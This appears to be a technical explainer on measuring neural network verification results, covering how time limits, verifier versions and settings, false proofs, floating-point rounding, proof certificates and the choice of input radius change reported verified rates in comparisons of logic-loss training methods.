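| 10 minutes | A | 58 | 40 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | B | 75 | 18 | 7 |

A leads B by 15 percentage points with a 30-second limit, but B leads by 17 with a 10-minute limit. The 30-second counts already showed that this reversal was possible, because A's true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 62% and B's from 40% to 85%.

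As in the test of the May 2026 results, a longer time limit can't reverse one network's lead over another if their ranges don't overlap. A shorter limit could still reverse it if the leading network's proofs take a long time.

### More true cases or faster proofs

The strict verified rate at a given limit is the product of two shares:

strict verified rate = (share of images for which the specification holds) × (share of those that the verifier proves in time).

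Suppose the specification holds for 60 of 100 images on network A and 80 of 100 on network B. With a 30-second limit, the verifier proves 92% of A's true cases and 50% of B's, so the reported rates are 0.60 × 0.92 = 55% for A and 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% for B. A has the higher reported rate because it is easier to verify, even though B satisfies the specification more often.

A logic loss can raise the share of cases where the rule holds, or the share of those cases that the verifier proves within the time limit. If it pushes the outputs further from the threshold, it will probably raise both, since rough bounds are then more often enough for a proof. Some training methods target the second share directly. For example, the 2018 method for inducing ReLU stability speeds up proofs by encouraging units to stay on one linear piece. Faster proofs help an engineer who has to verify the network, but they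 don't make the network break the rule less often.

From the published counts, we can work out the minimum part of a gain that comes from the specification holding on more images, rather than from faster proofs. In the 2025 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, DL2 has 300 more proofs than the baseline at radius 0.1 (495 against 195). The baseline also has 109 unresolved queries, so the specification could hold for as many as 304 of its images. DL2 therefore satisfies the specification on at least 191 more images than the baseline, and faster proofs could account for the other 109. At radius 0.2, the gain is 381 proofs, of which at least 325 come from the specification holding on more images. From radius 0.3 upwards, the whole gain comes from this, because Marabou refuted the specification for the baseline on every image.

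The same calculation leaves more doubt about the size of QLL's advantage over DL2. On the clothing and footwear rule, with QLL's parameter p set to 1, Flinkow and colleagues report verified shares of 97.4% for QLL and 31.0% for DL2 at the training radius. At least 30 points of this 66-point lead come from additional true cases, and up to 37 could come from faster proofs. At half the radius, QLL leads by 14 points (99.6% to 85.6%), of which only 5 certainly come from additional true cases.

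### When waiting longer does not help

Wu and colleagues ran the same queries on an early version of Marabou, again with a limit of one hour each. Of the first 100, the early version proved 5 within 30 seconds, 27 within 10 minutes and 37 within the hour. It left 9 unresolved after the full hour, which is 120 times the limit in the main experiments. Marabou 2.0 proved all 9, taking between 168 and 816 seconds for each.

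On two queries, the early version of Marabou ran for an hour without an answer, while Marabou 2.0 found a counterexample in less than two seconds. The newer version is not always faster, though. On another query, the early version found a counterexample in 0.2 seconds and Marabou 2.0 took 43 seconds, so only the early version would have found one within a 30-second limit. Of the 745 queries in the evaluation, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263.

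For some queries, changing the search method has far more effect than extending the time limit. A limit of "30 seconds" therefore describes an experiment properly only if the report also gives the verifier's version, its settings and the machine.

### What the main experiments could afford

In the 2025 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, verification took 18 hours and 53 minutes, or about nine seconds per query. Marabou left 1,425 queries unresolved across all networks and radii. If it ran the queries one after another, the unresolved ones took almost 12 hours, or 63% of the total time, and the others took about four seconds each on average.

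For the 2026 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues report about 8 days and 19 hours of verification, compared with 3 days and 17 hours of training. They used the same model of processor as in 2025, an Intel i9-13900KF, so 30 seconds should allow roughly the same amount of work in both years. Even a small increase in the limit can add days of verification, because there are seven experiments with up to 14 configurations in each, five random seeds and two radii.

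The limit also influenced which networks they trained. Verification has "severe scalability issues", they write, so they chose compact networks with few non-linear units to keep both training and verification tractable. The image networks have two convolutional layers, and only the first has a ReLU after it. That layer still has hundreds of ReLUs because it applies four filters across the whole picture, so Marabou's bounds have to settle most of them before splitting becomes practical. A larger network would probably leave more queries unresolved at 30 seconds. We can't tell from the results whether the logics would keep the same order on larger networks, and the researchers call their experiments "purely demonstrative".

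Rerunning only the unresolved queries with a higher limit takes less computing time than raising the limit for everything. If the verifier is correct, the settled queries don't need a second run. At radius 0.4 in the 2025 comparison, DL2 and fuzzy logic have 351 unresolved queries between them. Giving each of these 10 minutes would take at most 58.5 hours, about as long as all the training experiments in that paper. This would settle the order of the two if at least 162 of the 351 queries ended in either a proof for DL2 or a counterexample for fuzzy logic.

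A rerun with a longer time limit has to include every network in the comparison, with the same new limit for each. If only the favoured network gets more time, it can only gain proofs relative to its rivals. Retrying only that network at the old limit has the same effect, because a second try may succeed where the first failed. Publishing the counts at both limits also helps. If the longer run settles only a handful more queries, readers can see that the curve is nearly flat there. The count could still rise later, but a modest further extension is less attractive.

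### The rules of the verification competition

At VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each instance. Ladner and colleagues write that in the 2026 edition, these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark, for example 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each or six of one hour each. However, their report lists totals of 11.5 and 15 hours for two benchmarks. The average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds for a benchmark on classifying sentences to an hour for one whose network takes 1.2 million input values.

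Each team chooses one of three types of cloud machine that cost about the same, one with 64 virtual processors and two with a graphics processor. The organisers measure how long each tool needs to start up and adjust the time limits to account for this. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, an error or an "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

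Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped the time bonus for fast answers that year. A tool that answers in one second therefore gets the same score as one that answers just before the limit.

The competition compares tools on fixed networks, while research on logic losses uses one tool to compare networks. Both can set an explicit time limit for each instance, as long as every network gets the same limit for the same image. Both can also give no credit for unresolved queries, which matches the strict verified rate. Matching hardware by cost is useful when one tool needs a graphics processor and another does not. With a single tool, running every query on the same machine under the same load is simpler and fairer, since queries that share a processor can slow each other down.

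Awarding points for counterexamples would make a comparison of training methods badly misleading. At radius 0.4 in the 2025 comparison, Marabou refuted the baseline on all 500 images, which would earn it 5,000 points. The DL2 network, with 73 proofs and 283 counterexamples, would get 3,560, and the fuzzy logic network 2,930. The worst network would score highest because it is the easiest to refute. Rescaling the top score to 100 would then give DL2 a score of 71, which depends on the baseline's failures.

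The penalty for wrong answers also applies to the verifier. A wrongly reported proof makes the network's verified rate too high, and the remedy is to correct the result rather than deducting points from the network.

Some competition benchmarks also leave out easy instances. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that CROWN, a quick bounding method, could already verify. A benchmark from the same team for vision transformers, another type of image network, also excludes images on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a violation. The remaining instances better separate strong verifiers. In a comparison of training methods, this filtering would discard the images on which training had worked best, and different images for each network.

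## What the verifier can and cannot decide

A longer time limit helps only if the verifier's method can decide the query, and some methods cannot prove every true specification. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier *sound* if every specification it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it proves every true specification. In practice, a "complete" verifier is one that would decide every query it accepts, given unlimited time.

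A verifier that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound, because it would never verify a false specification. The verified count can omit true specifications if the verifier is incomplete and include false ones if it is unsound.

### A true specification that a loose bound cannot prove

The cheapest sound method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

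a = ReLU(x + 1), b = ReLU(x), y = a − b.

The specification requires y to stay at or above −0.5. The interval calculation has three steps:

- x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2.
- x lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
- The smallest a minus the largest b is −1, and the largest a minus the smallest b is 2, so y lies between −1 and 2.

The lower bound of −1 is below −0.5, so the method finds no proof. But the specification is true. For negative x, b is 0 and y = x + 1, which is at least 0. For all other x, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1. The bound is loose because it combines a = 0, which occurs only at x = −1, with b = 1, which occurs only at x = 1. The method ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same x. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for provable robustness, illustrates the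 method with 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where it gives the exact range because each input enters the calculation only once.

For the same network, the specification y ≥ 0.5 is false, since x = −1 gives an output of 0. The interval method computes the same lower bound of −1 and again finds no proof. "Not verified" can therefore describe a false specification or a true one that the method failed to prove. Over a set of images, the share that a sound but incomplete verifier proves is a lower bound on the share for which the specification holds, and the result alone doesn't show how large the gap is.

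A complete verifier combines bounds like these with case splits. Here, it can split the range of x at 0. In the left half, b is 0 and a is at least 0, so y is at least 0. In the right half, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so y is again at least 0. The two cases together prove that y is at least 0 over the whole range, which the single calculation could not. But if the complete verifier runs out of time before splitting, it has only the bound of −1 and returns "unknown", as the incomplete one does.

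Mao and colleagues trained a classifier of more than 10 million parameters on MNIST with PGD attacks. At radius 0.1, it classified 98.97% of the test images correctly even under strong attacks. They then ran their complete verifier, MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It proved none of the first ten images robust, and they put the certified rate at about 0%. Ten images are a small sample. If MN-BaB could prove a quarter of all images robust, it would still fail on all ten in a random sample about one time in 18. But sampling error can't account for a gap of nearly 99 points between accuracy under attack and the certified rate.

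### Training changes how loose the bounds are

Mao and colleagues also ran three verification methods on the same networks. They had trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, for a radius of 2/255. Interval bounds are the loosest of the three. CROWN-IBP gets tighter bounds by enclosing the ReLUs between straight lines, but it is still incomplete. MN-BaB adds case splits. The table shows the share of test images that each method certified and the share that withstood the attacks, which is an upper bound on the share any method could certify.

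| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

A different network ranks first under each of the three verification methods. MTL-IBP appears to fail completely with interval bounds, but it has the highest rate of all with MN-BaB.

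The training losses cause this difference. IBP training minimises a loss computed from the interval bounds, so the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight. MTL-IBP mixes a PGD loss with the interval loss, which has a weight of only 1% here. The resulting network satisfies the property on more images, but interval bounds can't prove it. Mao and colleagues found a related difference in how many ReLUs may switch between their two linear pieces. For the IBP network, sampling gave a lower limit of 0.97% and the interval bounds gave an upper limit of 1.26%. For MTL-IBP the limits were 1.53% and 3.42%, so more than half of the ReLUs that the interval bounds couldn't rule out may never switch.

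Running the same verifier on every network doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The logic losses in the two main experiments train on points found by PGD and include no term for the verifier's bounds, so an incomplete verifier would probably underrate networks trained with them. Marabou reduces this problem by splitting cases, but only within the 30-second limit.

### How much the choice of tool matters

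Two strong verifiers can give nearly identical results. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another complete verifier, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, both certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and only one of the two certified the remaining 15. At 8/255, they differed on 9 images. Combining their proofs could therefore raise either verifier's result by at most 0.15 percentage points. Because running both took much more computing time, the researchers used MN-BaB alone for the main results.

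This agreement has two explanations besides the maturity of the tools. Both tools bound the outputs and split cases in much the same way, as Mao and colleagues note, and most of the images were probably not hard to decide. The counts at 2/255 fit the MTL-IBP network in the table. If that is the network, it misclassified 3,231 of the images, with or without an attack, and no sound verifier could have certified those. That leaves about 330 images on which the tools either differed or both failed to find a proof.

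The tools differ far more on harder queries. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built 26 small networks and gave several verifiers 100 seconds per query. Strong attacks had found no counterexample for 260 of the queries, 40 of which concerned networks with one convolutional layer. Marabou's 2023 competition version proved 3 of those 40, and its 2024 version proved 18. Upgrading Marabou between two experiments could therefore have raised the reported success rate on these queries by 37.5 percentage points without any change to the networks.

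The number of queries a verifier proves also depends on its settings. NeuralSAT, another verifier, can split either on the ReLUs or on the input region. On the same 40 queries, it proved 19 by splitting on the ReLUs and 14 by splitting on the input region. On 20 queries about fully connected networks with only ten inputs, it proved 11 by splitting on the ReLUs and 17 by splitting on the input region.

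### A logic-trained network that defeated the tools

Some tools can't even start on a given network. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to find the middle of a Lego road in the camera image of a small robot car. They had 385 photographs, which they reduced to 112 × 112 grey pixels. One version of the network learned from the data alone, and another also had a logic loss from a fuzzy logic. The specification required the predicted coordinates to move by no more than a fixed amount when the pixels changed slightly. In tests during training, the logic loss drastically increased how often the network met this constraint. Then the researchers tried to prove it:

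| Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Not suitable for a network that outputs coordinates, unless modified |
| ERAN | "Unknown" after 5 seconds |
| Reluplex and BaB | Rejected the network within 0.4 seconds because of unsupported operations |
| nnenum | Stopped with an error after 0.7 seconds |
| NNV | Returned bounds on the output that were too wide to be useful |

None of these runs produced a proof. Bukhari and colleagues attribute the rejections to the network's max-pooling layers and final tanh function, which many tools don't support. The researchers could not run several other verifiers on the network because they could not install them in the framework they used.

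Only the NNV result compares the two versions. For one image and a change of 0.001 per pixel, NNV placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the logic-trained one. With a change of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image for both. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input. It may be, but loose bounds would give the same result, as they do in the interval example.

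If the researchers had published a strict verified rate, it would have been 0% for both versions, with an upper rate of 100%, so readers would have learned nothing about the logic loss from those figures.

### Comparing results from different verifiers

Suppose one paper reports a verified rate of 60% with one sound verifier, and another reports 50% for a different network with a second verifier. Each figure is a lower bound on its network's true rate, so the two figures do not show which network is better. The second verifier may have failed to prove more of the cases where the property holds. Mao and colleagues complain that papers on provable robustness often compare networks this way, quoting older results obtained with different verifiers and time budgets.

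Two networks can still be ranked if their ranges don't overlap. In the CIFAR-10 table, MN-BaB certified 64.41% of the images for MTL-IBP, while only 56.10% withstood attacks on the IBP network. MTL-IBP is therefore robust on more of these images, whichever verifier is used for the IBP network.

If two sound tools run on the same network, a proof from either is enough, so their proofs can be pooled. As with reruns, pooling must be done for every network compared.

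### False proofs from faulty verifiers

All of this assumes the proofs are correct. Verifiers are large programs, and a bug can make one report a proof where a counterexample exists. Such errors are hard to notice on ordinary benchmarks because nobody knows the correct answers to the hard queries. At VNN-COMP 2023, for example, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues recount that no participant found a counterexample there, and that the organisers later traced the unsound results to problems with an external solver.

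Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to catch false "verified" results. They trained networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby, then kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Because each of the resulting queries has a known counterexample, any "verified" result for one of them is false.

| Verifier | False proofs out of 206 | Networks affected |
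|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | Tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | None (transformers not supported) |
| PyRAT | 0 | None (transformers not supported) |

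The counts in this table come from multiplying the published percentages by the number of planted counterexamples in each network. Every query in the test was false and unusually deceptive, so the counts do not give error rates for ordinary use.

The errors occurred mainly in particular kinds of layer. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library whose code wrongly relied on a fixed relation between two settings of average-pooling layers. The library's developers have since corrected this. Marabou's developers suspected its link to an outside solver, but the cause of its false proofs remained unknown. On plain convolutional and fully connected networks with ReLUs, which most resemble those in the logic-loss experiments, no verifier gave a false proof for any of the 137 planted counterexamples.

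This is reassuring, but the test misses small faults. To check its sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the bounds that two of the verifiers computed. No false proof appeared until the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. When they made the tools skip random cases instead, a false proof appeared only after at least 38% of cases were skipped. The verifiers also timed out on many queries, and those queries could not reveal a false proof.

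### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The network that runs on a computer rounds after every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer of 1. The order of the terms can also change the result, and Szász and colleagues point out that parallel hardware may change that order between runs. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network but unsound for the one in use. Every verifier they tested missed faults in networks they had built to exploit this difference.

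Floating-point rounding also slightly changes ordinary functions. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, which computes x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a case in which the 32-bit version decreases. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at an x about 0.000003 larger. This drop of about 0.00000006 is enough to make a specification that is true of the exact function false of the 32-bit version.

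Rounding inside the verifier can be more serious. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that first computes how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. For a toy network with extremely small weights, rounding reduced this rate to 0, implying that the outputs never change. But the predicted class flips as the input crosses zero, so the certificate was wrong. A formally verified replacement computed a safe bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹² for the same network.

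One remedy would be to verify the program code that performs the calculation, including its rounding. So far this works badly. The SoftSign paper ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and an incorrect verdict on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

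Rounding affects refutations too. While preparing the report on VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers found inputs that broke a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another, which Kaulen and colleagues had not seen in earlier competitions. They therefore published two sets of results. One accepted only counterexamples that broke the specification exactly on the organisers' machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. Wu (2025) noted in a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place.

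The proof counts changed more visibly. In the main track, the tolerance removed 2 of PyRAT's 1,074 proofs, 12 of NeuralSAT's 1,382, 18 of CORA's 926 and 19 of NNV's 747, or between 0.2% and 2.5% of each tool's proofs. α,β-CROWN lost none of its 1,493. SobolBox, which finished last, lost 382 of 1,122.

Not all of these proofs are false. Suppose a specification requires an output of at least 3, and the lowest output in the region is 3.0000005. The specification holds and a proof of it is correct, but an input that produces this lowest output counts as a violation under the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rules in 2026. An input now has to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still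 gets credit, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that every verdict on the closest cases depends on the implementation.

A paper on logic losses could avoid much of this uncertainty by including each counterexample and reporting how far the output misses the threshold. If the minimum is 3, an output of 2.4 is a violation on any machine, but an output of 2.9999999 may be a violation on only some machines.

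### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the reader normally has to trust the program. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced the certificates that Marabou can write for such results.

Their small example has inputs x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, the second receives −2 times the first one's output, and the second one's output is the output of the network. Can it lie between 0.25 and 0.5? The proof has three cases:

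- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, the second one's input is −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2. But an active ReLU needs an input of at least 0.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so no such output exists. The certificate records the contradiction for each case and, where needed, the multipliers that combine the network's equations to produce it. The checker only has to redo the arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers.

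Isac and colleagues found that producing proof certificates added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's solving time on a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. This overhead may be larger for hard queries. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), proof size depends heavily on the number of case splits.

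The checker could also have bugs, but it is a much smaller program than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that directly verifying a mature verifier is close to infeasible, and reports that researchers have built a checker that has been proved correct. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

A certificate covers only the problem that the verifier received. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the verifier usually receives a copy of the network translated into ONNX, a common file format that has no formal definition of what its operations compute. If the translation changes the network, even a correct proof applies to the changed copy rather than the original. The certificate also does not remove the difference between real numbers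 and the rounded numbers the network uses when it runs.

### How large the errors are beside the gains

Verifier errors at the usual rate hardly affect the large gains from logic training. At radius 0.1 in the 2025 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, 300 of DL2's 495 proofs would have to be false to remove its lead over the baseline, even if all of the baseline's proofs were correct. If 2.5% of DL2's proofs were false, which is NNV's share under the tolerance, DL2 would lose about 13 proofs and its lead would shrink from 60 percentage points to a little over 57.

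However, a single percentage is a poor guide to the risk from bugs. Marabou 2023 gave 19 false proofs for the 20 planted counterexamples in vision transformers and none for the plain ReLU networks. A fault in the treatment of one layer type could invalidate a whole column of results. It could also favour one training method, if that method produces more of the cases that trigger the fault. For small networks, certificates would be a safeguard that takes little extra time. If they added 5.7% to the verification time of the 2025 comparison, that would be about 65 minutes, plus the time to check them.

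A single false proof could, however, remove a very small lead. On the rule against opposite dice faces, QLL's strict rate in the 2026 comparison is 0.2 points above STL's upper rate. If Marabou ran on all 68 test images for each of the five seeds, this lead is one query in 340.

In most published comparisons, unresolved queries are a much larger source of possible error than false proofs. At radius 0.4 in the 2025 comparison, a false-proof rate of 2.5% would affect about two of DL2's proofs, while 144 queries were unresolved.

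## How the size of the input region changes the result

If a network meets a condition at every point of a cube, it also meets it at every point of any smaller cube inside. A correct proof at radius 0.1 therefore also holds at every smaller radius. A counterexample at radius 0.05 is also a counterexample at every larger radius, because the larger cube contains it. So the share of images for which the specification holds can't rise as the radius grows.

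Experimenters can sometimes settle an unresolved query without running the verifier again. If Marabou times out on an image at radius 0.05 but proves the same property at 0.1, the property also holds at 0.05 because the larger region contains the smaller one.

As the radius grows, the true rates of networks trained with and without a logic loss both fall, but one may fall earlier than the other. The gain from logic training, which is the difference between the two rates, can therefore grow, shrink or change sign.

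### How much smaller is half a radius?

A cube of radius ε has sides of length 2ε, so its volume in 784 dimensions is (2ε)^784. Halving the radius divides the volume by 2^784, or about 10^236, so a proof at half the radius covers almost none of the full cube's volume. The colour photographs of dice have three values per pixel and 2,352 dimensions, so the factor for them is about 10^708.

But volume greatly exaggerates how much harder the larger cube is to satisfy. Suppose that, near some image, the score of the correct class is a linear function of the pixels with weights w₁ to w₇₈₄. Moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by

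ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|).

If the score is a linear function of the input, halving the radius halves the most the score can drop within the region. If the score at the image is 10, the threshold is 3 and the absolute weights add up to 50, then the score can drop by 5 at radius 0.1, where the rule holds, and by 10 at radius 0.2, where it fails. The rule starts to fail just above radius 7/50 = 0.14. Real networks are only piecewise linear, so their worst drop doesn't scale this neatly, but it is still a better guide than the region's volume to how the radius affects the result.

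*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes such volumes for 768-dimensional regions taken from the language model GPT-2, and notes that small increases in radius produce large increases in volume. In these regions, reducing the radius by 1% makes the volume about 2,250 times smaller. An improvement expressed as a ratio of volumes can therefore seem very large even when the radius has hardly changed.

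### The same networks at two radii

The main results table in the May 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues gives results only at the training radius, while the appendix also gives results at half that radius. For the rule that separates clothing from footwear, the training radius was 0.1. The table below gives means and standard deviations over five seeds, in percent.

| Network | Verified at 0.05 | Verified at 0.1 | Unresolved at 0.05 | Unresolved at 0.1 |
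|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.0 ± 11.0 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 12.4 ± 7.4 | 1.8 ± 2.5 |
| DL2 | 85.6 ± 6.7 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 8.8 ± 5.8 | 36.6 ± 11.8 |
| QLL (p = 5) | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 12.0 ± 11.7 |

DL2's gain over the baseline grows from 12 percentage points at the full radius to 32 at half the radius, while QLL's lead over DL2 shrinks from 56 points to 14. Reporting only the smaller radius would therefore make DL2 look better against both the baseline and QLL than reporting only the larger one.

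Assuming that Marabou proved at 0.05 whatever it proved at 0.1, the images fall into three groups: those with a proof at 0.1, those with a proof only at 0.05, and those with neither. The baseline has 19% of its images in the first group, 35% in the second and 46% in the third. DL2 has 31%, 55% and 14%, and QLL has 87%, 13% and almost none. DL2 differs from the baseline mainly in having fewer images in the third group and more in the second, so the size of its benefit depends on whether a proof only at 0.05 counts as a success. Most of QLL's images are in the first group, which counts as a success at either radius.

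The unresolved queries can't change the order of the three networks, because the networks' ranges don't overlap at either radius. But these queries leave the size of DL2's gain uncertain. The gain is between 10 and 49 points at the full radius and between 19 and 40 at half, so the counts don't establish that DL2 helps more at the smaller radius. QLL's lead over DL2 did shrink in these runs, from at least 19.6 points at the full radius to at most 14.2 at half.

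DL2's verified rate at 0.1 has a standard deviation of 19 points across seeds, so the standard error of the five-run average is about 8.5 points, and a gain of 12 points could easily be chance. The other three differences are all more than four times their standard errors. The baseline's "± 0.0" at 0.1 may be a misprint, since it would mean that all five networks had the same verified rate, although their rates at 0.05 varied by 11 points.

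On the "exactly one" rule for dice, the choice of radius even changes which networks beat the baseline. Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic in which "and" takes the smaller of two degrees of truth, is ahead of the baseline at radius 2/255 and behind it at the training radius of 4/255. The other three fuzzy logics do the same:

| Network | Verified at 2/255 | Verified at 4/255 | Unresolved at 2/255 | Unresolved at 4/255 |
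|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.6 ± 14.5 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 5.6 ± 3.0 |
| Gödel | 30.1 ± 11.4 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 10.3 ± 2.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 31.9 ± 8.4 | 5.9 ± 6.2 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 8.1 ± 3.1 |
| Product | 30.9 ± 6.4 | 3.4 ± 3.4 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 10.3 ± 2.9 |
| Yager | 28.9 ± 11.9 | 3.4 ± 3.1 | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 6.4 ± 0.8 |

This reversal is weak evidence that fuzzy logics help at half the radius and do harm at the full radius. At the full radius, Gödel's true rate is between 2.9% and 13.2% and the baseline's is between 6.2% and 11.8%, so Gödel could be ahead if the timeouts were resolved. The ranges of the other three logics also overlap with the baseline's. At half the radius, all four logics stay ahead of the baseline however the timeouts are resolved, though Yager does so by only a tenth of a point. But the leads are small. Gödel's lead of 2.5 points amounts to fewer than two of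 the 68 test images, while the standard deviations at that radius correspond to eight to ten images.

### Floors and ceilings

Two networks can have almost equal verified rates even if one is much better at moderate radii. This happens when the radius is so large that both fail on nearly every image (a floor effect) or so small that both succeed on nearly every image (a ceiling effect).

In the Fashion-MNIST experiment that requires the correct class to score highest, the baseline, DL2 and STL all have a verified rate of 0.0% at the training radius of 0.2. At 0.1, the baseline is still at zero, but DL2 reaches 6.2 ± 13.3% and STL 4.4 ± 8.2%. Even at 0.1, the two logics are hard to rank. Both standard deviations are larger than the means, so a few runs must account for most of the proofs, and 34.4% of DL2's queries and 22.0% of STL's are unresolved.

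In the MNIST experiment that requires the correct class to stay above a threshold, the gap in verification success between QLL and DL2 grows from about 4 percentage points at radius 0.05 to 69 at radius 0.1. At 0.05, both score close to the maximum, with QLL at 100% and DL2 at 95.6 ± 2.7%. At 0.1, QLL has 93.4 ± 9.4% and DL2 has 24.2 ± 10.3%. A paper that reported only the smaller radius might reasonably conclude that DL2 is almost as good as QLL.

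For the rule that the correct class must score highest, QLL's gain over the baseline starts slightly negative at radius zero, climbs steeply as the radius grows, and eventually returns to zero. A cube of radius zero contains only the image itself, so the verification rate there is the ordinary prediction accuracy. On MNIST this is 97.6% for the baseline and 96.1% for QLL, a gain of −1.5 points. QLL verifies 88.2% at radius 0.1 and 46.0% at radius 0.2, while the baseline verifies 0% at both. At radius 1, the cube contains every possible image, including images of all the other digits, so any network that can tell digits apart would score 0%.

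*VNN* (2023), which compares ordinary MNIST classifiers with versions modified to be easier to verify, has a similar pattern. For one small network, the table below lists the verified rates at five increasing radii, first with the verifier ERAN and then with SafeDeep:

| Radius | ERAN, original | ERAN, modified | Gain | SafeDeep, original | SafeDeep, modified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
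| Smallest | 90.5% | 92.5% | 2 | 91.5% | 93% | 1.5 |
| Second | 68.5% | 85.5% | 17 | 78% | 87.5% | 9.5 |
| Third | 22.5% | 75.5% | 53 | 41% | 79.5% | 38.5 |
| Fourth | 1% | 32% | 31 | 3% | 45% | 42 |
| Largest | 0.5% | 9.5% | 9 | 1% | 13% | 12 |

The same modification could therefore appear to gain 2 points or 53. The radius with the largest gain also depends on the verifier. At the third radius, SafeDeep proves more queries than ERAN for the original network, which leaves less room for improvement, and SafeDeep's largest gain comes at the fourth radius.

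These humps come partly from measuring success as a percentage, which cannot exceed 100%. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* instead measures training by a proved bound on how far the output can move, which has no such limit. The researchers compared two kinds of robust training with a model that had neither, at input radii of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The improvement generally grew with the radius, except at 0.01, where they suspect that the benefit of robust training did not yet outweigh the loss of accuracy.

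### Training at one radius and verifying at another

Verifying a network at half its training radius tests it on an easier task than the one it was trained for. There are good reasons to do this, but also to be suspicious of it.

Verifying a network at a smaller radius than it was trained on can be reasonable, because the training radius is an optimiser setting and users care about the radius their application requires. PGD misses some violations, so training on a larger cube may leave a useful margin. Suppose an engineer needs the correct MNIST class to score highest at radius 0.1. For the QLL networks trained at 0.2, the verifier proves this for 88.2 ± 2.7% of the images and leaves only 0.8% unresolved. At 0.2, the result for the same networks is lower and far less precise, with 46.0 ± 23.2% verified and 30.0 ± 28.8% unresolved.

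A smaller radius doesn't always reduce the number of timeouts. In the clothing experiment, the share of the baseline's queries left unresolved rises from 1.8% at the full radius to 12.4% at half the radius, where fewer queries are easy to refute.

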